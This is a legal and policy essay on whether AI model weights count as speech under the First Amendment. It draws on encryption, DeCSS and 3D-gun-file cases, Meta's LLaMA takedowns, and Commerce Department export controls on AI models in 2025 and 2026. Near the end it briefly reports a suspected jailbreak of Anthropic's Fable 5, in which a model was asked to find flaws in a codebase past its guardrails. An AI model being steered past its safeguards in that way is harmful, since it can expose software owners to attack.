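On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's case and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and in March the parties were still filing papers, including a *Letter Brief* that the court had ordered. The rehearing never took place. The case went back to the district court, where Bernstein renewed his challenge in 2002. In October 2003 the judge dismissed it and told him he could return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him. Two later accounts describe the ending differently, and the record supports neither. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes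 that the State Department settled with Bernstein. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

Bernstein therefore got most of what he wanted without a final ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented him, calls the case a legal victory and notes that published encryption code no longer needs prior approval. But the slogan "code is speech" rests more on the panel's opinion than on any other decision, and that opinion has no legal force.

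### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at a university in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that export controls on encryption covered four of his five programs. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he might need a licence for the electronic version. He sued without applying for one, and the district court ruled that encryption source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect.

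In *Junger v. Daley* (April 2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He wrote that a program's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. He discussed intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but he did not say which side should win. The rules had changed while the appeal was pending, so he told the district court to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

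*Junger* is still good law and binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It gives publishers there a right to have a court examine controls on source code, but does not guarantee a right to publish. It does not mention model weights, and its reasoning depends on people reading the code.

*Corley* shows how far the government can restrict code even after a court accepts that code is speech. Eric Corley posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, on the website of his magazine for hackers. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans distributing such tools. After a trial, the district court barred him from posting the program and from knowingly linking to other sites that carried it, according to the appeals opinion in *Universal v. Corley*.

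The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) upheld the order. The judges agreed that DeCSS was partly speech and went further than the other courts on object code, remarking that a novel written entirely in 1s and 0s would still have the protection of a novel. But the law was aimed at what DeCSS did to a DVD and would have applied however little the code conveyed to its readers. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found that preventing piracy was a good enough reason for the restriction. It also gave weight to speed, because a program can do its work almost as soon as someone runs it, whereas a recipe does nothing until a person understands it and acts on it.

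*Corley* binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution guarantees a right to copy parts of a film for purposes such as criticism. Because they were reviewing an injunction issued after a trial, they also had no reason to decide what safeguards the law would require before an official could refuse a licence. None of the four cases reached the Supreme Court.

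### The case that weights are instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein accepts that source code can be speech but thinks that weights fall well outside the reasoning of these cases. People write source code for other people to read, whereas training produces weights automatically, and even an expert cannot tell what a model does by looking at them. Weights also take up far more space than a program like Snuffle. At 1,000 numbers to a page, the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 would fill 320 million pages, so printing them as a book, as was done with PGP, would be useless.

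Researchers learn from weights by running a model or analysing it with other software, and they share weights so that colleagues can check their results. Rozenshtein argues that this does not make weights speech, using a comparison from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not turn padlocks into speech, since otherwise any object would be speech about itself. Rozenshtein gives a similar reply to the suggestion that weights are scientific data. Even if weights summarise their training text, people mainly use them to make a computer produce something.

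In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion and describe sharing weights as conduct. They distinguish the weights from the text a model generates, which readers may have a right to receive. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write and discuss in readable code, but not the weights.

Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein* to argue that model weights are unprotected because people can't read them. They overstate the ruling when they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, since the panel only declined to decide the question. *Corley* doesn't support them either, because its example of a novel written in 1s and 0s treats unreadable code as speech if it encodes something a person wrote. The better argument against protecting weights is that nobody wrote what they encode.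 That argument would still hold if researchers learned to interpret the inside of a model, whereas an argument from unreadability might not.

Judge Nelson's dissent applies more strongly to weights than it did to Snuffle, because some cryptographers studied Bernstein's four pages, whereas nearly everyone who downloads a large model wants to run it.

### The case for strict scrutiny

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, almost reverses Mark and Scher's position. Paradis treats the algorithms as instructions, which courts have usually protected less, and the weights as data that represent a huge collection of speech. People choose that collection carefully, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social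 media companies, a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that compiling and curating other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do much of the work. Paradis sees no reason why that protection should disappear when a developer encodes the compilation in a model.

Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable. A compact disc is a pattern of pits until a machine decodes it, and the First Amendment protects music and nonsense verse that state no particular idea. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, similarly counts choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails as editorial decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) was more cautious and told the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor rules on open models to the First Amendment.

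The comparison with a compact disc is less persuasive than it first appears, because decoding a disc reproduces a recorded performance, while running a model produces text that neither its developer nor the people in its training data wrote. Paradis concedes that models transform their source material far more than a disc does but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter. That is a fair description of the law, which developed before anyone had to consider such a file. The argument about curation is stronger. A government that banned weights because the model criticised the president would plainly be suppressing a viewpoint, and even Rozenshtein agrees that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

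Yet treating weights as speech would not always lead to strict scrutiny, because the government's reason for acting still matters, as it did in *Corley*. A rule for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing would apply regardless of the views expressed in its output, so the government could argue for intermediate scrutiny. A rule for models that produce instructions for making a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content. The amount of computing is a crude sign of danger and catches harmless models, but a rule aimed more precisely at dangerous answers is more likely to face strict scrutiny.

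In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, legal scholars Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed, against First Amendment objections. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to show that they had reasonably excluded extremely hazardous abilities or to add precautions, which a developer of open weights probably could not do. They argued that the bill regulated weights for what they do, so it deserved intermediate scrutiny at most and would survive it. This argument works well for a model that breaks into networks by itself, but less well for one whose danger lies in the text it gives a reader.

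### A user's right to run a model

Opponents of controls do not need to show that model weights are speech, because a ban on sharing weights could still violate the rights of people who use a model to write or who want to read what it produces. Even if weights are no more expressive than a printing press, the government could not ban presses without interfering with people who want to print. Rozenshtein concedes a version of this point, that a video game's object code may not be speech but banning the game's sale would violate players' rights.

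Barthold relies on the right to receive information whatever its source, an argument that is especially useful for foreign models. Americans who read what a Chinese company publishes can count on the First Amendment even if the company, publishing from China, cannot. The Supreme Court upheld this right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

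Rozenshtein answers that most people use hosted models and so do not need the weights. That is true, but it is a poor answer for those who run a model locally because they want privacy or a model that nobody can withdraw. Fletcher made a related point about privacy in *Bernstein*, suggesting that encryption controls could affect everyone who might use encryption, as well as the right to speak anonymously.

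The right would still have limits. In a separate article, Salib compares AI systems to loudspeakers, which the government may regulate under a less demanding test than speech itself. The Supreme Court also applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, in its TikTok decision of January 2025. The law at issue required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, where the app had 170 million users. The Court assumed that the law raised a First Amendment issue but upheld it because of the data that China might collect.

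How much this helps users depends on which models the rule would still let them run. A government ban on all open weights would end private use of capable models, and the user's argument against it would be very strong. If the government delayed only the few most dangerous models, people could still run hundreds of others at home. They would then be claiming a right to the best tool available, and the case for that is much weaker.

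### A licence requirement under each test

Suppose Congress required anyone in the United States to get a licence from the Commerce Department before posting the weights of a model that could break into a well-defended network on its own. The department would grant the licence if it found the release consistent with national security, which is roughly the standard it applied to encryption exports in the 1990s. Whether the law survived a First Amendment challenge would depend heavily on how a court classified the weights and the rule.

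| How the court sees the rule | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts no speech | A rational reason | The licence requirement stands |
| It restricts speech because of what the weights do | An important interest, a real harm, a material reduction in that harm and a reasonable fit | It probably stands if comparable weights are not already public |
| It restricts speech because of what the weights express | A compelling interest and no less restrictive measure that would work | It probably falls, though a strong national security case might save it |
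| It is a prior restraint on speech | Limits on discretion and the *Freedman* safeguards | It falls as written, but Congress could repair it |

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could easily show that protecting hospitals and power stations from attack is important, but it would have more trouble showing that the licence reduces the danger, because a foreign developer may publish an equally capable model a few months later. The government would have to argue that the delay itself is valuable, with evidence that defenders use the time to repair flaws. Judge Richey did not ask for such evidence in *Karn*. A judge who followed *Junger* might, because in that case the Sixth Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's demand for harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". The outcome could therefore depend more on how much the court trusts officials on national security than on whether it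 calls weights speech.

Paradis notes that courts have upheld some national security laws under strict scrutiny. The government would still have to explain why it could not rely on milder measures, such as a short delay for testing or a requirement to remove dangerous material from the training data.

Prior restraint is easier to fix, at least in theory. Congress could define the dangerous ability, give the department 30 days to test the model, and let the developer publish unless the department went to court and proved its case. Mark and Scher expect a scheme with proper safeguards to survive even if courts protect weights as speech. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now doubt that old laws give agencies such broad powers. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme include speech protections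 now, before courts settle whether weights are speech. This is sensible because deadlines and judicial review would protect developers from arbitrary officials in either case.

The safeguards fit weights less well than films, however. If a censor missed a deadline, the authorities could still stop later showings of an obscene film, but nobody can recall weights that a developer posts after the department misses its deadline. A longer deadline would reduce that risk but make the scheme harder to defend. The best compromise may be a short deadline that a judge can extend when the government produces specific evidence of danger, with the burden of proof on the government each time.

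Unpublished criteria would do badly under any version of this test. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the administration had not released its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. If officials used such a framework to block the publication of weights and a court treated the weights as speech, the government would face the same objection to official discretion as it did in *Bernstein*.

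These results are predictions, because the courts do not seem to have settled the question as of December 2026. Vagle still called it unclear on 28 October. A month earlier, Thorlin (2026) judged in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings had left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### The exemption for informational materials

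A president who wanted to act without a new law might use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president block many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. But in 1988 Congress removed the power to block imports and exports of informational materials, such as books and films. In 1994 it extended this exemption to every format and means of transmission and added CD-ROMs to its listed examples. The exemption also bars indirect restrictions. In 2020 two federal courts relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the app's users exchange videos and other informational materials.

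Whether weights qualify for the exemption depends on the statute, so a developer could win on this point even if weights are not speech under the Constitution. The statute's broad wording on formats supports the developer, as does Paradis's description of weights as data. But most of the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, and the Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran deny the exemption to exports of software that the EAR controls. A court might treat weights as more like that software than like a film.

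IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is weaker for exports than for imports. It does not cover certain exports that the government controls for security reasons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides the main authority for the EAR, repeats the exemption but lets the Commerce Secretary override it for purposes such as preventing the spread of weapons. Neither exception covers imports, so if a president used IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading a foreign model, the government would probably have to persuade a court that weights are not informational materials.

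## Court orders and takedowns against files already online

When the Second Circuit upheld the order against Eric Corley in November 2001, the DVD-decryption program DeCSS had been online for two years and other people had copied it to hundreds of websites. The order the film studios had won bound Corley, but not the strangers who already had the file. The State Department had the same problem with blueprints for a plastic pistol, and so did Meta with the weights of its first LLaMA model.

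### DeCSS and its mirrors

Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS in the autumn of 1999. The studios wrote to websites that carried it, and some took it down. On 14 January 2000 the studios sued Corley and two other men, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2009). Within a week Judge Lewis Kaplan barred all three from posting the program. The other two settled, so the final order, which Kaplan issued after a trial that summer, covered Corley, his company 2600 Enterprises and the people who worked for them. It did not bind people who had posted copies independently, whom the studios would have had to sue as well.

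The January order forbade Corley to post DeCSS, and he removed it from his site. But he linked to other sites that carried the program, a practice he called electronic civil disobedience. By July his list had grown to nearly 500 of these copies, known as mirrors, according to the trial opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. People could still find the program through his site for months after the order.

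After the trial Kaplan banned the links as well. He worried that such a ban could frighten people who only wanted to write about DeCSS, so he limited it to those who knew that the linked site offered the program, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked in order to spread it.

Corley's side argued that an order was pointless because DeCSS was already everywhere. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but replied that if he accepted the argument, future defendants would encourage others to copy a file quickly and then plead that an order would come too late. He also compared DeCSS to a contagious disease. Closing a poisoned well ends an outbreak if the well is the only source, but not if each patient infects others. Kaplan used the comparison to justify banning distribution of the program, since suing individual pirates would come too late. The comparison also explains why an order against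 one publisher could not contain DeCSS.

A California appeals court accepted a version of Corley's argument under trade secret law. The group that licenses DVD encryption had sued in California and also won an order in January 2000. The appeals court overturned that order in 2004 because so many people already had the information that it was probably no longer secret. Copyright law does not require secrecy, so wide copying did not undo Kaplan's order.

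By then few people needed DeCSS. VideoLAN, a volunteer project that began in France, offered a free software library that let media players read encrypted discs, and people could still download the library twenty years after the order. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003.

Companies that tried to sell DVD-copying software did much worse. In 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios, which sold its copying software in shops, to stop selling products that broke the encryption, and the company closed within months. RealNetworks launched a copying program in 2008, lost in court in 2009 and gave it up the next year. The film studios never stopped people from copying DVDs at home with free software, but they kept a simple commercial product off the American market.

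### The Liberator pistol

Defense Distributed, a Texas group, began posting files for gun parts in December 2012. In early May 2013 it released the Liberator, which it advertised as the first fully 3D-printable handgun, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). On 8 May the State Department sent the group a letter saying that it might have broken arms export rules. In the letter, which The Truth About Guns published, the department demanded that the group take down the Liberator and nine other files until officials had reviewed them. The department reasoned that posting a file online disclosed it to foreigners.

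Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, believed that the rules did not apply but removed the files anyway. The Washington Times (2013) reported on 10 May that the files were still available elsewhere. According to the Small Arms Defense Journal's *Defense Distributed*, the group said that users had downloaded them "hundreds of thousands of times" within days. The group had an incentive to publicize a large number, but even a hundredth of that many copies would have been too many to recall.

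The review dragged on, and Defense Distributed sued. In September 2016 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2016) refused to let it resume posting while the case continued. If the court allowed posting and the government later won, the files would stay online "essentially forever" on foreign websites (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016), whereas a refusal would only delay the company if it later won. This is a good argument for stopping a first release, but it was much weaker for the Liberator, which foreign websites already had, than for designs the company had not yet posted.

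In July 2018 the Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay $39,581 in costs, according to WorldECR's *Defense Distributed wins right to publish gun blueprint online* (2018). A group of states immediately sued the federal government in Seattle, where a judge temporarily restored the old restrictions. New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened the company with legal action. The files were off the company's website by 31 July.

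From August to November, Defense Distributed mailed the gun files to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead, according to Krause's (2026) opinion for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The export rules did not forbid an American company from sending files to Americans. In November 2019 the Seattle judge ruled that the State Department had lifted its controls unlawfully, which kept the restrictions in force. Two months later, Thalen found in *Federal rule change could allow 3D-printed gun blueprints back online* that gun blueprints were still spreading "unabated". Nearly seven years of letters, lawsuits and injunctions had affected where Defense Distributed could publish but had done little to reduce the supply of files.

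### Section 734.7(c)

In January 2020 the US government moved control of most civilian firearms and their designs from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules, the EAR, exclude published material, which would have freed gun files already online, so Commerce wrote an exception to keep them under control. States won an order that kept gun files under the State Department, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it in April 2021 after finding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer. The exception took effect for these files on 26 May 2021, according to International Trade Insights (2021).

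The exception is paragraph (c) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*. It keeps software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the central part that holds the firing mechanism), under the EAR. The paragraph applies if someone has posted the software or technology on the internet in an electronic format and it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or other computer-controlled machine. Commerce updated the list of covered firearms in April 2024. The paragraph was still in force in August 2026, although in September 2025 the department had rescinded other Biden-era firearms export rules.

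This wording leaves an essay on gun design unrestricted, and apparently a printed book of machine code too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR, issued guidance on how it would treat other cases.

| What someone does | How the bureau treats it |
|---|---|
| Posts a file that is ready to print | Needs a licence first, and the bureau's policy is to refuse |
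| Reposts a file that has been online for years | Needs a separate licence, even if the original publisher had one |
| Posts a design that ordinary software can turn into a printable file with little effort | Same as a ready file |
| Posts half of a file now and supplies the rest later | May count as illegal evasion |
| Runs a website that checks that every user is an American or Canadian in one of those countries | Needs no licence, but asking users to tick a box is not enough |
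| E-mails a file to a foreigner | May need a licence under other parts of the EAR |
| Prints a gun at home in the United States | Outside the bureau's powers |

Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million for each violation, but the Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have announced any penalty under paragraph (c) as of December 2026. The bureau says its case against the printing company 3D Systems concerned technical data e-mailed to China, and that a defence contractor alerted the government after noticing a suspicious price quotation. An anonymous person who reposts a gun file leaves much less to investigate than a business that trades with defence contractors, which leaves invoices and has partners who may report it.

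The rule may have an effect despite the lack of penalties, because publishers who obey it are not penalised. Defense Distributed has published its files online again since 2020, but now screens visitors. It excludes everyone outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. In a court filing reported by Florida Bulldog (2025), the company accused a rival file-sharing network, the Gatalog, of taking its business by dealing illegally in gun files. This is a competitor's allegation, but it suggests that publishers who pay for screening might help enforce such a rule, since they have a reason to pursue those who don't.

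New Jersey went further than the federal government and, in November 2018, made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law on free speech grounds and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had not explained what its files expressed and had turned down a chance to add those facts to its complaint.

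That ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, and it makes model weights more difficult to defend as speech. *Junger* left a program's function for a later stage, but the Third Circuit requires a publisher to show first that the code expresses something, which is harder to do for weights. In August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

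Congress or Commerce could copy paragraph (c) for AI by listing a class of models and keeping their weights under the EAR even after someone posts them. The readiness test would be easier to apply to weights than to gun designs, since complete weights have little use except to run or modify a model. The rule would also cover people who repost the file. But it would be an export rule, so Americans could still share the weights with one another and misuse them at home. If a court treated weights as speech, a policy of refusing every licence would also be open to challenge as a prior restraint.

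### Printed guns at crime scenes

Police in 20 American cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to an NPR story carried by WUFT (2025) on data from Everytown, a gun control group. Printed guns are still a small share of the crime guns police recover. Everytown's full report covered nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over five years, according to Briefly's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*.

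The rise is strong evidence that people can get the files and use them, but poor evidence about the effect of any one order. Printers became cheaper and designs improved over the same years, and police may have become better at recognising printed guns. Nobody recorded which file produced each weapon or where its maker found the file. The numbers also come only from cities that supplied data, and the country has nearly 18,000 police departments, according to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025).

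Section 734.7(c) restricts sending files abroad, so even perfect American figures would be a bad test of it. A test would have to count printed guns in other countries and trace their designs to websites under American control. A useful test of New Jersey's law would compare recoveries of printed guns there with recoveries in similar states without such a law, before and after 2018. Everytown's total for 20 cities does not allow that comparison.

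### Meta's notices against LLaMA

The person who leaked LLaMA in March 2023 used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. No central server holds the file, so its owner has no single company to send a complaint to. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the leak included all four sizes of the model, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites for sharing code and models.

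Meta sent copyright notices to websites hosting those copies. American law protects a website from liability for what its users posted if it promptly removes the material after such a notice. The user can object, and the copyright owner must then sue within about two weeks to keep the material down. The owner can start this process without a judge, and the website has little reason to resist. Meta could therefore act even though American courts had not ruled on whether copyright protects model weights.

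Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, named one GitHub project, llama-dl, which helped people download the weights. Meta's agent had reviewed what the notice called a representative number of copies of the project, and wrote that most copies infringed too. GitHub then applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. A single e-mail was enough to cover them all, but a check based on a sample can also include projects that did nothing wrong.

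The weights remained available. On 6 June, three months after the leak, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability" and its possible use for fraud and malware. Unofficial copies of the smallest version were still on Hugging Face in 2024. By then people had less reason to look for them, because in July 2023 Meta had released a better model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

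Meta's licence probably restrained people more than its takedown notices did. The university researchers who built Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain the original weights separately. Because the licence allowed only research use, companies could not openly build products on the leaked model. This encouraged other developers to produce substitutes, and within about two months they had released models of similar size that businesses could use freely.

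### What the orders changed

Corley, Defense Distributed and GitHub all removed what they were told to remove. Orders work well against people and companies that can be identified, located and penalized. But the files stayed online because other people, who had received no order, already had copies. The lawsuit against Corley may have led to more copies, since many people posted DeCSS in protest.

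Pressure on large platforms still matters because most people look there first. Facebook bans instructions for printing guns, according to 3D Printing Industry, so a curious teenager is less likely to come across them. The same article says that Dagoma, a French maker of 3D printers, released fake gun files to waste the time of people looking for working ones. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up after a removal or a fake file. As with encryption, the effect is probably largest for casual users.

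Platforms may have more power over large AI models than they had over DeCSS, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt. The four LLaMA models contained about 118 billion numbers, which take up roughly 236 gigabytes at two bytes each. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion, would need 640 gigabytes in the same format. Few people can afford to offer files of that size to thousands of strangers from their own server, so losing a major host would slow the spread. BitTorrent weakens this effect by sharing the uploading among the downloaders, and LLaMA spread that way. A government that has models removed from hosting sites should therefore expect to delay their spread, especially for large models that few people have yet downloaded.

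California has acted against people in other states who host gun files (Bearing Arms, 2026), and it has also gone after a supplier of printing materials. In October 2026 it sued Polymaker, which sells plastic for 3D printers, according to Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker*. The state argues that the company turned an ordinary plastic into a regulated gun part by marketing to people who print guns. That argument may or may not succeed, but a plastic supplier is easier to find than everyone who has a copy of a gun file.

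## Two attempts to put AI models under export control, 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department keeps printable gun files under the Export Administration Regulations even after someone has posted them online, but it has never done so for AI models. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models, then dropped the rule before enforcing it. In June 2026 it ordered one company, Anthropic, to block foreigners' access to two models, and withdrew the order after 18 days. Both measures depended on someone who held the weights privately and could comply, so neither applied to models anyone could already download.

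### The published exclusion and category 4E091

Under the published exclusion, software is outside the EAR once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. The exclusion helps the rules avoid conflict with the First Amendment, and it spares officials from licensing copies of software anyone can already get. Oddly, it also means that a developer may need a licence to send model weights to one foreign company but not to post the same weights for the whole world.

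On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it concerned chips, but it also added the weights of advanced models to the Commerce Department's control list, as category 4E091. The bureau wanted the best American models to be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions", according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide to the rule, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

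The category covered a model's weights if the developer had kept them private and had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token reaches 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. Training it would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about four months at 40% of their rated speed.

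For models above the threshold, the need for a licence depended mainly on who would receive the weights.

| What a developer does | What 4E091 required |
|---|---|
| Sends private weights to a company based in India | A licence, which officials would normally refuse |
| Sends private weights to a company based in Japan or one of 17 other allied countries | No licence, if the company stores them securely and certifies how it will use them |
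| Trains a model abroad on chips that fall under American export rules, and keeps the weights private | The same as for a model made in the United States |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | No licence |

The bureau left published weights out because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Politics may have played a part. A Just Security article opposing export controls on open models links the decision to the backlash against SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on large models. The exclusion also made little difference at first, since King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model above the threshold in January 2025.

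Open models limited the control on closed ones too. 4E091 did not cover a closed model that was less powerful than the best open-weight model, however much computing had gone into it. If an American company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and kept it private, and a Chinese developer then published a better one, the American company could send its model's weights to India without a licence. This makes sense, because the customer in India could download the better model anyway, but it meant that a developer anywhere in the world could shrink the American control by publishing a good enough model. If officials had judged power by test scores, and open models had kept catching up at their recent pace, many closed models would have become exportable without a licence within about half a year of their release.

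Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the bureau, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, so nobody found out how well it worked. The department said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

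### Training operations as a measure of danger

A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is convenient because a developer can calculate that number before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the number indicates danger only if more dangerous models take more computing to train. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed figures that cast doubt on that assumption.

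Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. These totals cover the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If 4E091 had been in force, it would not have stopped Anthropic from sending the private weights of these models anywhere in the world.

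The threshold might still have covered Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models and the two that the government restricted in June. Kaplan's statement applies to most Claude models, but Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that these two may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

Even so, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly, as Nesov's own guesses illustrate. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better training methods have since cut the computing needed for the same result to a third. A developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, right at the threshold, and after one more improvement such a model would fall outside the control.

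Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a lower threshold. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier models, it described 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for rules on large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. He expects the lower one to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures.

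Lowering the compute threshold suits some rules better than others. A duty to report safety tests is a small burden for a large developer, so it does little harm if it also covers some safe models, but an export licence requirement can shut a developer out of a whole market. A threshold low enough to include every dangerous model would put many harmless ones under that requirement, and officials would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved. They would also depend on companies to report honestly how much compute they used in training, since laboratories usually keep this secret. Testing what the finished model can do would be a better basis for refusing a licence, even though officials would have to wait until the model was trained.

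### The directive of 12 June 2026

Because 4E091 was out of use, the department had no general control on AI models when it became worried about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", the company must "submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign national. According to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by News Times (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

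Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. It did not apply to foreign citizens with permanent residence. Graylin and Rosenwasser overlook this exception in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) when they write that such a ban locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. They cite a foreign-born share of up to 70% among technical staff, but many of those people are citizens or permanent residents.

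Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Officials have regularly sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, often before announcing a wider rule. Just Security called this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it closed off to every foreigner models that no export control had covered before.

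The legal basis was a poor fit for the order. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a section of the EAR on military intelligence, which concerns users from a defined set of countries such as China and Russia. His order also covered civilians in countries such as Canada, and he named no military use. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law suits a new AI model better, but it does not settle whether using the model counts as exporting it. In a letter dated 18 June, members of Congress told the department that it appeared to have made a significant new use of its powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

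Since Lutnick gave no reason, the only detailed account comes from Anthropic, the company he restricted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) traces the order to a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Fortune (2026) also reported that the administration feared users could get around the guardrails.

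Anthropic had reason to play the finding down, but the reported request shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. Programmers ask models to fix code every day, and an attacker can use the same answer to find the flaws. Anthropic accepted that no provider could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and argued that if one narrow example justified a recall, no leading laboratory could release anything. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

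Anthropic then shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not tell its users' nationalities in real time. Internet addresses suggest where users are, but the order treated a French student in Boston the same as one in Paris. The identity checks that Anthropic already ran on some users would not have solved the problem, because a driving licence does not prove citizenship. Its other models stayed available.

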